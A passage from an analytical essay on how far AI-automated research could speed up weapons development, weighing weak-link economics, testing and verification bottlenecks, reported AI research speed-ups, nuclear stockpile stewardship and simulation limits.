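The ceilings also depend on the starting point. A commenter on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an essay about AI research, imagines a world with today's computers but only one slow researcher. The same formula would imply that billions of superintelligences could speed up that researcher's work only about fourfold. This is absurd, because today's researchers already work far more than four times faster than that. Starting C and P at the same level assumes that weapons programmes now have a sensible balance of engineers and equipment. If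 they are short of good engineers, the gain could be much larger than the table suggests.

In Benjamin Jones's model, a research team that saves money on thinking can spend it on the remaining tasks. If half the budget goes on thinking and thinking becomes free, the team can buy twice as much of everything else, and the ceiling rises from 2 to 4. A weapons programme could use the savings to buy more parts and hire more technicians, but it can't always buy an earlier slot on a test range.

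Jones's model also implies that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. In his example, he assumes an elasticity of 0.5 and lets all research machines, including AI, become infinitely productive. Progress can then be at most four times faster if AI has taken over a quarter of the tasks that human researchers do now, and at most 225 times faster if it has taken over 90 percent. A tenfold speed-up requires it to take over about half. For weapons, a robot that can assemble and instrument a prototype might therefore be worth more than another improvement in design ability.

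### Why one slow part can hold up a weapon

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) call necessary steps of this kind "weak links". In their model of the economy, every task is essential, so even infinite output of some tasks leaves total output finite, and the scarcest task sets the limit. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* illustrates this with the desktop computer, which now has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, though its owner isn't 100 million times more productive.

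Jones and Tonetti also estimate from historical data that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but had kept improving the machines they used for tasks already automated, 87 percent of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. This supports Benjamin Jones's point about the range of tasks. But the estimate relies on an AI model's judgement of which tasks businesses automated in each year, a method Jones and Tonetti call "heroic".

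Weapons would probably gain less from automated research than the average field. This is because an economy can grow by doing more of whatever has become easy, but a missile needs its engine, seeker (the sensor that finds the target), heat-resistant material and fuze all to work. Suppose four teams develop these parts at the same time, and each part would normally take ten years. If AI cuts the engine, seeker and fuze to one year each but doesn't speed up the material, the missile still takes ten years, even though the average speed-up across the four fields is 7.75 times.

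Benjamin Jones suggests judging how strong such bottlenecks are by asking whether one mistake can ruin the result. He cites rocket design as work that is highly sensitive to mistakes. A weapon may also have to wait until its least mature technology is ready. GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) says that technologies less mature than recommended have caused delays and higher costs in government programmes.

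Future Combat Systems, a US Army programme of new weapons and information technology, is an extreme case. According to Nextgov's *GAO Guide Helps Agencies Tell When Emerging Tech is Primetime Ready* (2016), GAO found in 2008 that 42 of the programme's 44 critical elements were still immature halfway through the schedule, and the Army later scrapped it. The case shows how many technologies one programme can depend on, but because so many were immature, it doesn't show that a single immature technology can make a weapon fail.

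A weak link can also be intellectual work, such as writing software. If automated programmers had prevented the AARGM-ER missile's software problems, the programme would have moved at the speed of its next slowest part. AI could therefore save a lot of time on a weapon whose worst problem is intellectual, but almost no time on one whose development is held up by a material.

The same problem can recur after a weapon is finished. Benjamin Jones describes a "double bottleneck", in which weak links slow each research project and the slowest projects then hold back the whole economy. Military forces are similar because their weapons depend on other systems. A missile with twice the range is of limited use without sensors that can find targets at that distance, so one slow programme can reduce the value of several fast ones.

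Even economists who stress weak links accept that growth could become extremely fast once AI removes them. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) allows for this if AI automates the production of both goods and ideas. Charles Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which every industry automates as fast as the computer industry has, and growth explodes only around 2060, when the last weak links are gone. Because they project historical rates of automation forward, their simulation doesn't cover the case in which AI beats top experts at nearly everything within two years.

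### Ways around the physical limits

All these calculations start from today's methods, and methods change. Duraisamy admits that the shares of thinking and physical work could shift once AI passes some threshold. Similarly, economists' estimates of the elasticity in ordinary industry tend to be higher over longer periods. If a factory suddenly gets twice as many workers and no new equipment, the workers get in each other's way at first, but managers gradually find ways of working that suit the new mix. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* argues from this that the elasticity in AI research could be close to one, and that fast-thinking AI might reorganise the work within days or weeks. The essay also notes that economists often estimate elasticities from data in which the ratio of labour to equipment varies only about twofold. It is therefore uncertain what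 those estimates imply when thinking increases 10,000-fold.

To achieve a tenfold speed-up in weapons development, developers would need methods that use far less physical work, and would have to adopt them early in the decade. Reorganising a test programme probably takes longer than reorganising software. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of engineers trying to make a robot factory more productive. However many of today's engineers join the team, they can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Better tools, such as a simulator accurate enough to test many changes at once, could raise this limit. Trammell also thinks that a lack of researchers has usually held technology back more than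 the difficulty of dividing up the work. If that is true of weapons, the first large increase in thinking would bring substantial gains before the limit mattered.

More thinking could also remove physical steps. Suppose the six years of physical work in the 12-year programme consist of four 18-month rounds of building and testing, and that thinking takes no time. If better designs cut the four rounds to two, the programme takes three years and is four times faster. If the weapon works first time, the programme takes 18 months and is eight times faster. Reaching the factor of 10 would still require shortening that single round.

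How many rounds of testing AI could remove depends on whether engineers could have predicted the failures from what they already knew. Better thinking could probably have prevented the failed AARGM-ER flight, but it is less likely to predict that a new material will crack under conditions in which nobody has tested it. DeBardeleben similarly argues that a validated simulation can rule out many candidates before they reach an experiment, but that its predictions depend on existing measurements.

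Designers might instead avoid the slowest part. The essay on compute bottlenecks contrasts the weakest link with a "strongest link", meaning there may be several routes to the same goal and only one has to be fast. A missile designer could choose a proven engine and a familiar alloy, accept some extra weight, and put the new ideas into guidance and software. Or a military could use many cheap drones in place of one advanced aircraft.

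This reply works only if the faster design can do the job. Drones built from commercial parts show that familiar components can make a new kind of weapon. But a navy can't make a noisy submarine quieter just by writing better software for it, and a designer who always avoids new materials gives up whatever those materials would have made possible. Avoiding whatever is slow to build or test might therefore produce many new weapons quickly but miss some of the advances that a century of ordinary research would have brought.

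Finally, physical inputs can grow. With an elasticity of 0.5 and unlimited thinking, five times as much equipment and hands-on work would be enough for ten times the research output. Epoch AI expects AI to speed up science mainly by automating work across the economy and building the infrastructure that experiments need, and thinks economic growth could eventually become ten times faster or more. On this view, physical limits would delay the acceleration until AI had spread through industry, and might matter much less after that.

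*My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by a contributor to that scenario, offers the Willow Run bomber factory as a precedent for converting industry quickly. The American government asked Ford to build the factory during the Second World War, and three years later it was making a bomber every hour. The scenario's forecasters think superintelligence could achieve a similar conversion in one year, though the contributor is sceptical. Even if it took three years, most of a decade would remain for faster research. But the factory had nearly unlimited money and government support, and Ford already knew how to build and staff factories. A country would need similar advantages to produce specialised test equipment as quickly, and it may have much less existing industry to convert.

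Robots could also make individual physical steps faster. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) modelled an acceleration of about 25 times for mainly physical laboratory tasks. At that rate, six years of physical work would take about three months, and the limits in Amdahl's law would almost disappear. The figure is based on automated laboratories that run many experiments in parallel, around the clock. DeBardeleben expects such laboratories to help most where researchers can standardise specimens, procedures and instruments, and much less where the work depends on large facilities. Automation might therefore greatly speed up mixing and measuring alloy samples, but speed up flight tests of a complete missile much less. Extra equipment also cannot speed up tests that must be done one after another.

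## The case that some weapons would speed up far more than others

Engineers can test some weapons in minutes and others only after years of construction, so AI could greatly speed up the first kind and barely affect the second. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue for a version of this view in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. They write that AI is "unevenly upsetting timescales" in science and technology. Much of the unevenness comes from differences in how easily researchers can check whether an answer is right.

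### Two clocks

Generous and colleagues describe defence planning as relying on two clocks, one for how fast a country develops its own weapons and one for how fast science gives its rivals new options. Planners could design a weapon to last for decades because they had a rough idea of what science would make possible in that time. Generous and colleagues expect AI to make these two speeds diverge.

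Some weapons are very slow to build or modify. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the US Navy plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. If AI made the relevant science only three times faster, rivals would gain 33 years' worth of new options in the 11 years the Navy needs to build one submarine.

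To show that scientific progress has already sped up, Generous and colleagues imagine an analyst in about 2010 or 2015 who extrapolates the rate of progress at that time in three fields.

| Field | Progress at the old rate | What AI achieved by about 2023 | When the old rate would have matched it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Accuracy on the most complex proteins rose from about 14% in 1994 to 32% in 2016 | Predictions nearly as good as measurements | The 2070s |
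| Weather simulation | Computing speed doubled every 18 months | Simulations up to 45,000 times faster | 2045 |
| New inorganic compounds | About 2,500 stable structures a year | Nearly 400,000 structures | After 160 years |

These are large jumps, but in all three fields the AI produced predictions, the kind of work one would expect it to speed up most. Someone still has to make and test the candidate compounds, for instance. The fields also had plenty of data for checking the predictions. Generous and colleagues treat weather as representative of the complex simulations that weapons designers use, but forecasters get new observations every day, while missile designers get new flight data only when someone fires a missile.

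AI might also help fields that depend on experiments by combining ideas from people who have never met. Generous and colleagues cite research by Sourati and Evans, who found that important new materials were discovered more slowly when the researchers who knew the necessary concepts were several human connections apart. Discovery slowed by more than 50 percent on average, and by over a decade in some cases. An AI system familiar with all the relevant fields could avoid that delay, though all the time saved would come before the first experiment.

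### Cheap checks and huge numbers of attempts

Generous and colleagues explain the value of cheap checks with an example from code-breaking. Suppose six mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, look for a faster way to factor large numbers, which would break some widely used codes. A very efficient team might produce one promising idea a year, for about $1.4 million. AI agents could generate and test a thousand new algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars.

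If "a few hundred" means $300, each AI attempt costs 30 cents, and the team's idea costs nearly five million times as much. An AI attempt could be a million times less likely to succeed and still be better value. Generous and colleagues call this approach "scientific strip-mining". They argue that countries may need to make enormous numbers of attempts, because one success is enough when checking is cheap.

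How well the approach works depends on how long each check takes. Suppose one design in 10,000 works. A computer that checks one design per second gets through all 10,000 in under three hours. A workshop that needs a day for each takes 27 years. Checks done two months apart, roughly the gap between PrSM's first flights, would take almost 1,700 years.

In practice, engineers would use a simulation to discard most of the missile designs and flight-test the rest, so the length of the search would depend heavily on the simulation's accuracy. Suppose it passes the one good design but also 1 percent of the bad ones. About 101 designs then reach the flight tests, and the engineers find the good one on the 51st flight on average. At one flight every two months, that takes eight and a half years. If the simulation passes only 0.1 percent of the bad ones, about 11 designs are left and the search takes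 about a year.

In this example, a more accurate simulation saves more than seven years. Having AI propose ten times as many designs of the same quality wouldn't shorten the search, because the share of good designs among those reaching flight tests would stay the same. Better designers could help by raising that share. But where only a flight test can identify the good designs, the number of automated researchers matters much less than it does in code-breaking.

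Generous and colleagues list shaped charges (explosives that focus their force), code-breaking and new methods of identifying undersea vehicles among the problems whose solutions are easy to check. Some of these are easier to check than others. Anyone can confirm a factoring algorithm's answer by multiplying the factors together. Researchers could check a method of identifying submarines against old recordings just as quickly, but the recordings might not include a rival's newest boat, and then someone would have to test the method at sea.

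In November 2025, Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, but this did little to reassure them because a country would try to keep one secret. They also guess that rivals are using AI, or soon will, to generate and evaluate "tens of thousands of breakthroughs in critical military technologies each week". They give no evidence for that number, and it makes sense only as a count of proposals, most of which would fail.

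### Why cyber weapons would probably come first

In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee that advanced AI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", one that would give a decisive advantage to whoever gets it first. The testimony draws on a paper Mitre wrote with RAND colleague Joel Predd. Its leading example is a cyberattack that exploits so many weaknesses in an enemy's defences that the enemy can't retaliate with one of its own. Mitre asks what the US government would do if an AI company could produce the equivalent of a million top programmers on demand.

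Software weapons are a natural first candidate because they are finished once the code is written. No factory has to build them, and copies cost almost nothing. Attackers can test an attack on a copy of the target system, see whether it worked and try again, without a test range or ammunition. AI is already good at this work. According to Anthropic, its Claude Mythos Preview model could find and exploit weaknesses in almost every piece of software that the company's researchers pointed it at.

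A decisive first strike would be much harder to test than a single attack. Suppose the strike has to disable 20 separate systems, and each attack independently has a 95 percent chance of working. All 20 would succeed only about 36 percent of the time. For a 90 percent chance that all 20 succeed, each attack would need to be about 99.5 percent reliable. The attackers might not have exact copies of all 20 systems, and the enemy could change any of them before the strike. They couldn't rehearse on the real systems without risking discovery. AI might therefore produce the individual tools within days, but a government might take far longer to trust that they would work together.

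Mitre adds that adopting a new technology has historically mattered more than achieving the breakthrough first. Armed forces have to learn what a new tool can do and change how they operate. In a video accompanying the testimony, Mitre urges the government to look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon" and let military operators experiment with AI. Such experiments would help with adoption, which could otherwise use up much of the time saved by faster development.

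### What AI has sped up so far

Code-breaking provides some of the clearest evidence of a speed-up. In July 2026, Anthropic reported an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview found, developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. One researcher, who was not an expert in that branch of cryptography, gave it occasional guidance, mostly on managing the project.

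The attack cut the expected work of breaking the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, and nobody had deployed any version. The ratio of two years to 60 hours, about 290, doesn't measure how much the research was compressed, because the reviewers weren't working on HAWK continuously and nobody knows how long they would have needed to find the same attack.

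In about a week of nearly independent work, the same model also made an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, 200 to 800 times faster. Two Anthropic researchers then needed almost a month to become confident that the attack was correct. The Hacker News (2026) identified verification as the visible bottleneck.

The two results took different amounts of checking because a computer can run the HAWK attack from start to finish. The AES attack would require an attacker to obtain 2^105 encrypted messages, which is impossible in practice, so the researchers had to work through the mathematics. They weren't cryptographers, and experts might have been faster. But checking took about four-fifths of the total time, so even if the AI had found the attack instantly, the project would have been only about 1.25 times faster.

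Even work that consists entirely of thinking can therefore be slow to check. AI could probably do much of the checking in mathematics, which would remove this delay.

Broader measurements also show the fastest gains where checks are easy. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured AI's time horizon for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The time horizon is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months.

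METR also tried tasks that need more judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train AI partly by rewarding correct answers, which is hard to do when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. Epoch AI warns that the recent acceleration in AI abilities may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to verify.

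When answers are easy to check, developers can use the checks to train better AI, and the AI can then use them to test large numbers of answers. Both advantages would apply to much of a missile's guidance software. They would apply less to deciding which missile an army should build, because the army might not find out whether it chose well until it fought a war.

There is less evidence for hardware. Generous and colleagues report that NASA has begun to use AI in designing complex engineered systems, and that the major chip companies use it to plan the layout of their chips. Both examples concern the design stage, and neither includes a figure for how much sooner a finished spacecraft or chip was ready, so they can't be used to estimate a compression factor for a weapon.

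### Speed-ups inside AI companies

AI companies have measured their own research more closely. This research suits automation because the experiments run on computers and researchers can often measure the results automatically. If AI had not sped up this work, we would expect even less from it in weapons development.

The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

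Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a main estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate of improvement, with a wide 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the acceleration. Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

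Anthropic's own account was slightly more cautious. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company publicly described a large gain in research speed from AI, but less than a doubling. A private version put the central estimate just below a factor of 2. METR used figures from that version to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

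By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant speed-up in Google DeepMind's AI progress, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes.

OpenAI's figures suggest one reason why a company can automate much of its work without speeding up as much overall. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but expected overall progress to lag behind these measures because AI research has many possible bottlenecks. Two months later, OpenAI's AI agents could finish, without help, 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training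 runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for running finished models. So AI's abilities can vary widely even within one company's software work.

Benchmark results may also overstate what AI can do in a real workplace. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths projected from benchmark scores with data from inside AI companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the projected tasks were 33 times as long as those AI could handle at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those it could handle at Google. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that most benchmarks cover software engineering and leave out work such as thinking of research ideas and choosing between them.

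A speed-up of about twofold is far below the tenfold one claimed for weapons, but it comes from AI that still works under human direction. Aschenbrenner, like MacAskill and Moorhouse, is writing about much more capable systems. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that Anthropic's gain rules out the strongest version of the bottleneck view, in which extra labour is almost useless without more computing power. Davidson accepts that a shortage of computing power could still limit progress later, and the equal-shares formula for thinking and equipment supports that caution. If AI accounts for 80 percent of a 1.9-fold acceleration, it contributes a speed-up of about 1.7. With an elasticity of 0.5, six times as much thinking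 would produce that gain, but no amount of thinking could raise the speed-up above 2. The data so far are therefore compatible with either a low ceiling or much faster progress to come.

### How long one check takes for each kind of weapon

The table below compares what developers would have to do to test whether a new design works. The times for submarines and warheads come from Generous and colleagues, and the missile figure from PrSM. The others are rough estimates, except the upper end for cyber tools, which is based on one of Anthropic's later code-breaking attacks. Anthropic could confirm that attack in a few hours by choosing a random key and checking whether the attack recovered it.

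| Weapon class | What checks a new design | Time for one check |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tools | An attack on a copy of the target system | Seconds to hours |
| Software for existing weapons | Simulated runs, then a flight or firing for important changes | Minutes in simulation, weeks or months for a flight |
| Small drones | Test flights, then use in combat | Hours to days for a test flight |
| Missiles and aircraft | Flights of a prototype with measuring instruments | About two months between PrSM's first flights; a repeat flight by an existing aircraft can take days |
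| Submarines | Sea trials of a complete boat | About 11 years to build the first Columbia-class boat |
| Nuclear warheads | Simulations, laboratory experiments and inspection of parts | About 10 years for a whole programme of modest changes |

The times for submarines and warheads cover much more than a test, because developers have to build or modify a complete weapon before they can check it. They can check parts much sooner. A submarine's designers can run its software on a computer, try a pump on a bench and tow a model of the hull through a tank. AI could speed up many of these smaller cycles, which might help the designers make fewer mistakes in the full-size boat.

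Weapons differ greatly in how often they can be tested and redesigned. In ten years, a team that tests a cyber tool once an hour could complete more than 87,000 cycles of testing and redesign, while a missile team that flies a test every two months could complete 60. The Navy would need slightly more than ten years to finish its first Columbia-class submarine.

A single weapon can also contain parts from several rows of the table. An existing missile might get better guidance software every few months while its motor stays the same for 20 years. The software updates would improve the missile much sooner than a new design could, but only within the limits of its range, sensors and internal space.

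The weapons that take longest to develop could also lose value because other fields move faster. If AI quickly improved the software that detects submarines, a navy might have to respond with boats designed a decade earlier. Generous and colleagues doubt that modifications could always fix such weaknesses in time. They suggest preparing a wide range of other ways to attack, including options the United States developed but never deployed, although they recognise that this could set off a destabilising arms race.

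## Whether simulation can replace physical tests

Missile designers could skip years of flight tests if a simulation reliably showed them which designs would work. Engineers already simulate almost everything they build. People disagree about how many of the remaining tests engineers could drop, and whether automated researchers could write simulations good enough to replace most of them.

### How a simulation works

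An engineering simulation starts from equations that describe how matter behaves. For the air around a missile, the equations express the conservation of mass, momentum and energy. Nobody can solve them exactly for such a complicated shape, so the program divides the air into millions of small cells. It calculates how the pressure, speed and temperature in each cell change over a tiny time step, then repeats the calculation for the next step.

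Smaller cells give more accurate results but require far more computation. Halving the width of every cell produces eight times as many cells and usually requires time steps half as long, so the computer does 16 times the work. If engineers had a computer ten million times faster and used all the extra speed for smaller cells, they could make the cells only about 56 times narrower (the fourth root of ten million).

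Some of the physics happens on scales smaller than any grid cell a computer can practically simulate. Turbulent air, for instance, breaks up into eddies, many smaller than a millimetre. Engineers use a simpler formula for the eddies' average effect, and choose its constants so that the results match measurements from wind tunnels or earlier flights. So the simulation relies on old experiments even when nobody does a new one.

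Verification means checking that a simulation program solves its equations correctly. AI could do nearly all of this, because it takes only mathematics and computing. Those are not enough for validation, which means checking the simulation against measurements of the real thing, preferably ones that nobody used to choose its constants, to learn where engineers can trust it.

A simulation can pass validation and still fail badly outside the range of the measurements. For example, engineers might model the heating of a missile's nose as proportional to the cube of its speed, but leave out a second effect that adds 0.1 percent to the heating at Mach 1, the speed of sound. If this percentage also grows with the cube of speed, the effect adds 0.8 percent at Mach 2, which measurements accurate to 1 percent would miss, and doubles the heating at Mach 10.

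The engineers could not discover the effect from the Mach 2 data. They might still expect it from theory, and automated researchers could be much better than people at thinking of such possibilities. But listing effects that might matter is easier than calculating how large each one is, and nobody can check the calculations without measurements. New weapons often pose this problem, since much of what makes them new is that they go faster, get hotter or use materials in untried ways.

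### Thirty years without nuclear tests

American nuclear weapons provide the strongest case for replacing physical tests with simulation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Introducing Certification of Technical Necessity for Resumption of Nuclear Explosive Testing* reports that the United States conducted over 1,000 explosive nuclear tests in nearly five decades. The country stopped these tests in 1992, and its Stockpile Stewardship Program has since relied on simulations, laboratory experiments and the old test data. In October 2025, President Trump announced an order to resume testing nuclear weapons. CISAC's *Resumed U.S. Nuclear Testing?* notes that the energy secretary clarified four days later that the government didn't intend to set off nuclear explosions.

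Miller (2025) defends the programme in detail in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing*. Miller used to direct Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear warheads, and played a major part in setting up the programme, so the account isn't neutral.

Miller estimates that computing power has increased about ten million times over 30 years. Simulations now include physics that earlier computers couldn't handle and details of how factories make the warheads. When the country still tested, designers often had to choose different constants for different tests, even within one family of designs. Today's simulations can match the tests of broad categories of warhead, often without much adjustment. This is a gain in understanding, because a formula that needs new constants for every test can't predict much. But no single approach to simulation can yet reproduce all the old tests.

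New measurements were as important as new computers. At Livermore, the giant laser of the National Ignition Facility (NIF) lets scientists study materials at the temperatures and pressures of a nuclear explosion. In place of nuclear tests, scientists also run subcritical experiments, in which chemical explosives act on too little plutonium to cause a nuclear explosion. The Federation of American Scientists (2017) says their main purpose is to find and reduce uncertainties about how weapons perform. It also reports that JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, found a gap in the country's ability to carry out these experiments. JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) mentions delays in building the equipment meant to improve that ability.

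One success suggests that better theory and simulations can solve problems that testing can't. From the 1960s, simulations made it look as if energy had gone missing in nuclear tests, which would violate conservation of energy. Decades of further testing didn't explain the discrepancy. Scientists solved it with better theory and simulations, which they confirmed by experiment. Automated researchers might have solved it years earlier.

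The evidence from NIF is more mixed. Miller treats its first fusion ignition, in December 2022, as a reason for confidence in stewardship, because both efforts combined simulation with experiments in the same way. But Livermore had aimed for ignition by 2012. Even with some of the best simulations in the world, the laboratory needed ten more years of experiments and redesign to reach conditions that nobody had produced there before.

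Miller also argues that nuclear tests never contributed as much as people assume. There were too few for useful statistics, and almost none used a weapon in the form the military would use. Instruments could rarely show what happened inside the device. Experts therefore always had to combine test results with simulations, other experiments and their own judgement. This makes the end of testing less risky than it sounds, but also makes stewardship a weaker precedent for missiles. Missile developers can fly several complete prototypes and measure a lot on each flight, so they would lose more information if they stopped testing.

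### Known designs and new ones

The laboratories judge a warhead partly by comparing its margin with the uncertainty in the prediction. The margin is the gap between the predicted performance and the point at which the weapon would fail. Suppose a component must produce at least 100 units of energy and the simulation predicts 130, so the margin is 30. If the prediction could be wrong by 10, the margin is three times the uncertainty, and a full test would probably add little. If the design is less familiar and the prediction could be wrong by 40, the ratio falls to 0.75 and the component might fail.

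The designers could then do experiments to reduce the uncertainty, or change the design so that the prediction rises to 180 and the ratio to 2. More margin can therefore replace some testing, although it often makes the weapon heavier, larger or less capable. A weapon that has to outperform all earlier ones may have little room for extra margin.

Simulation has a good record for existing warheads. The Federation of American Scientists reports that a JASON study of refurbished warheads found the laboratories could extend the warheads' lives for decades with no expected loss of confidence. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025) says its methods are also good enough to certify modernised warheads without new nuclear tests. But *The Scientific Foundation for Assessing the Nuclear Performance of Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that the laboratories can't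 adequately meet their responsibility for ageing weapons without nuclear tests.

The evidence is thinner for new designs. In the 2000s, the government considered one called the Reliable Replacement Warhead. Its designers started from tested designs and increased the margin. The National Academies found that comparing margins with uncertainties could help certify any new design without nuclear tests. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How to Test a (New) Nuclear Bomb* recounts that an official at the agency that runs the laboratories told reporters the government had already tested the warhead's first stage.

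JASON still wasn't satisfied, and its 2007 review, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *JASON Questions RRW* (2007), called for new experiments, better computing tools and a clearer understanding of how their results related to the old tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reliable Replacement Warhead Is a Symptom, Not the Solution* interprets the review to mean that certification without a test was possible but the design wasn't ready for it. The United States abandoned the warhead before anyone settled the question.

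JASON's *Technical Considerations for the Evolving U.S. Nuclear-Weapons Stockpile* (2015) raises a similar doubt about designs that would combine old nuclear components with a safer type of explosive. Far fewer past tests were relevant to this combination than to current warheads, so JASON thought the uncertainties might be larger. It found the early work encouraging but thought it was too soon to tell whether the laboratories could certify such a design.

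Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) plans to certify the W87-1 warhead, which uses new materials and manufacturing methods, without a nuclear explosion. The Washington Times (2024) describes the W93 as the first new American warhead in 40 years and reports that it is also planned without nuclear testing. But these warheads are new only in a narrow sense. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Stockpile Stewardship Program* stresses that the W87-1 design is strongly based on past nuclear tests, and Miller expects the designs now under consideration to stay within a "well-tested" range. Miller considers the approach valid only while changes are well grounded in the old test data and the margins are large enough.

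A maker of familiar missiles could probably use the same approach to update them with fewer test flights. For a new kind of weapon, automated researchers could search the results of tests on older ones, but JASON warns that some statistical analyses of historical data are "difficult, and risky" when the tests weren't designed to identify the effect in question. Better analysts would make fewer mistakes with such data, but if two causes always changed together in the old tests, no analysis of those tests alone could separate their effects.

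Stewardship is also weak evidence that replacing tests saves time. The United States adopted it to avoid nuclear explosions, and has spent three decades and a lot of money on it. Miller recalls that in 1974, after one design performed badly, a team at Livermore designed, built and successfully tested a completely new one in about four months. Modest changes now typically take a decade, mainly because the factories are fragile and slow to respond, but also because organisations have become less willing to take risks. Miller doesn't blame the lack of testing for the delay, and better simulations wouldn't fix either of its causes.

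### Faster simulations and better ones

Automated researchers could also make simulations much faster by training surrogate models, which are AI models that approximate the output of a slow physics simulation. To build one, researchers run the simulation many times with different inputs and train a neural network on the results. The network can then estimate the output for new inputs without solving the equations, often in a fraction of a second.

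The weather model FourCastNet works in a similar way. It was trained on decades of reconstructed global weather to predict how the atmosphere changes over six hours, and it makes longer forecasts by repeating that step. Generous and colleagues quote a 45,000-fold speed-up for FourCastNet and add that speed-ups vary widely between applications.

The full speed-up applies only once the surrogate exists. Suppose a missile simulation takes ten hours and a team wants to compare a million designs. Simulating them all would take ten million hours of computing. Instead, the team runs the simulation 1,000 times, which takes 10,000 hours, and uses the results to train a surrogate that is 45,000 times faster. The surrogate then evaluates the million designs in about 222 hours. Not counting the time spent training the surrogate on those results, the whole job is about 1,000 times faster.

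None of this makes the simulation more accurate. If it overestimates a missile's range by 5 percent because one of its constants is wrong, a perfect surrogate overestimates it by 5 percent too. An imperfect surrogate adds errors of its own, and these tend to be larger for designs unlike those in its training data.

Searching more designs can increase the error in the chosen design's result, because the design that looks best may be the one with the largest error in its favour. Suppose a million designs all have the same drag, and the simulation's errors are random with a standard deviation of 3 percent. The best-looking design will seem to have nearly 15 percent less drag than average. In practice, similar designs would have similar errors, so the effect would be smaller, but the team would still have to test the designs that looked best.

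FourCastNet partly avoids this problem because the reconstructed weather it was trained on includes real observations as well as the output of a physics model. An AI that learns from measurements can become more accurate than the simulation it replaces, but missile designers have far fewer measurements than weather forecasters.

Speed can still improve accuracy indirectly. With a fast surrogate model, engineers can vary every uncertain constant thousands of times and find the few that change the result. They can then design physical tests to measure those constants, which might make several test flights unnecessary.

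### An aircraft designed on a computer

Boeing's T-7A Red Hawk, a jet for training US Air Force pilots, shows what digital design has achieved so far. Boeing's *T-7A Red Hawk, straight and level* (2021) describes how the aircraft went from a computer design to its first flight in 36 months. Accurate digital designs also let workers join the prototypes' fuselage sections in 30 minutes instead of the usual 24 hours, according to Aviation Week. The aircraft's supporters expected simulation to replace much of the real-world testing and save similar amounts of time later in development, as The War Zone's *T-7A Delays Compound Pilot Shortage, Expose Digital Engineering Pitfalls* recounts.

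The prototype first flew in 2016, but by November 2026 the aircraft hadn't formally entered service. Seck (2026) reports in *Too easy to fly?* that it could do so in 2027. If it does, those first 36 months will have been only about a fifth of the 14 years from computer design to service. GAO reports that most developmental testing will last until April 2028, and tests of less important requirements until May 2029.

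The early prototypes didn't shorten official testing much either. According to Aviation Week, the Pentagon's test office won't accept their flights as formal test data because the prototypes differ substantially from the five aircraft Boeing built for the test programme.

The table lists the main problems and gives a rough judgement of whether better simulation could have prevented them.

| Problem with the T-7A | Could better simulation have prevented it? |
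|---|---|
| Wing rock, a side-to-side rolling when the nose is high | Perhaps, but the airflow in these conditions is turbulent and hard to model |
| An escape system that didn't protect smaller pilots well enough | Partly, if engineers had good data on how such pilots move during an ejection |
| Software that took longer than expected | Partly, by finding faults before flight |
| Too few spare parts and problems with maintenance staff | No |
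| Faulty projectors in the ground training system | Probably not |

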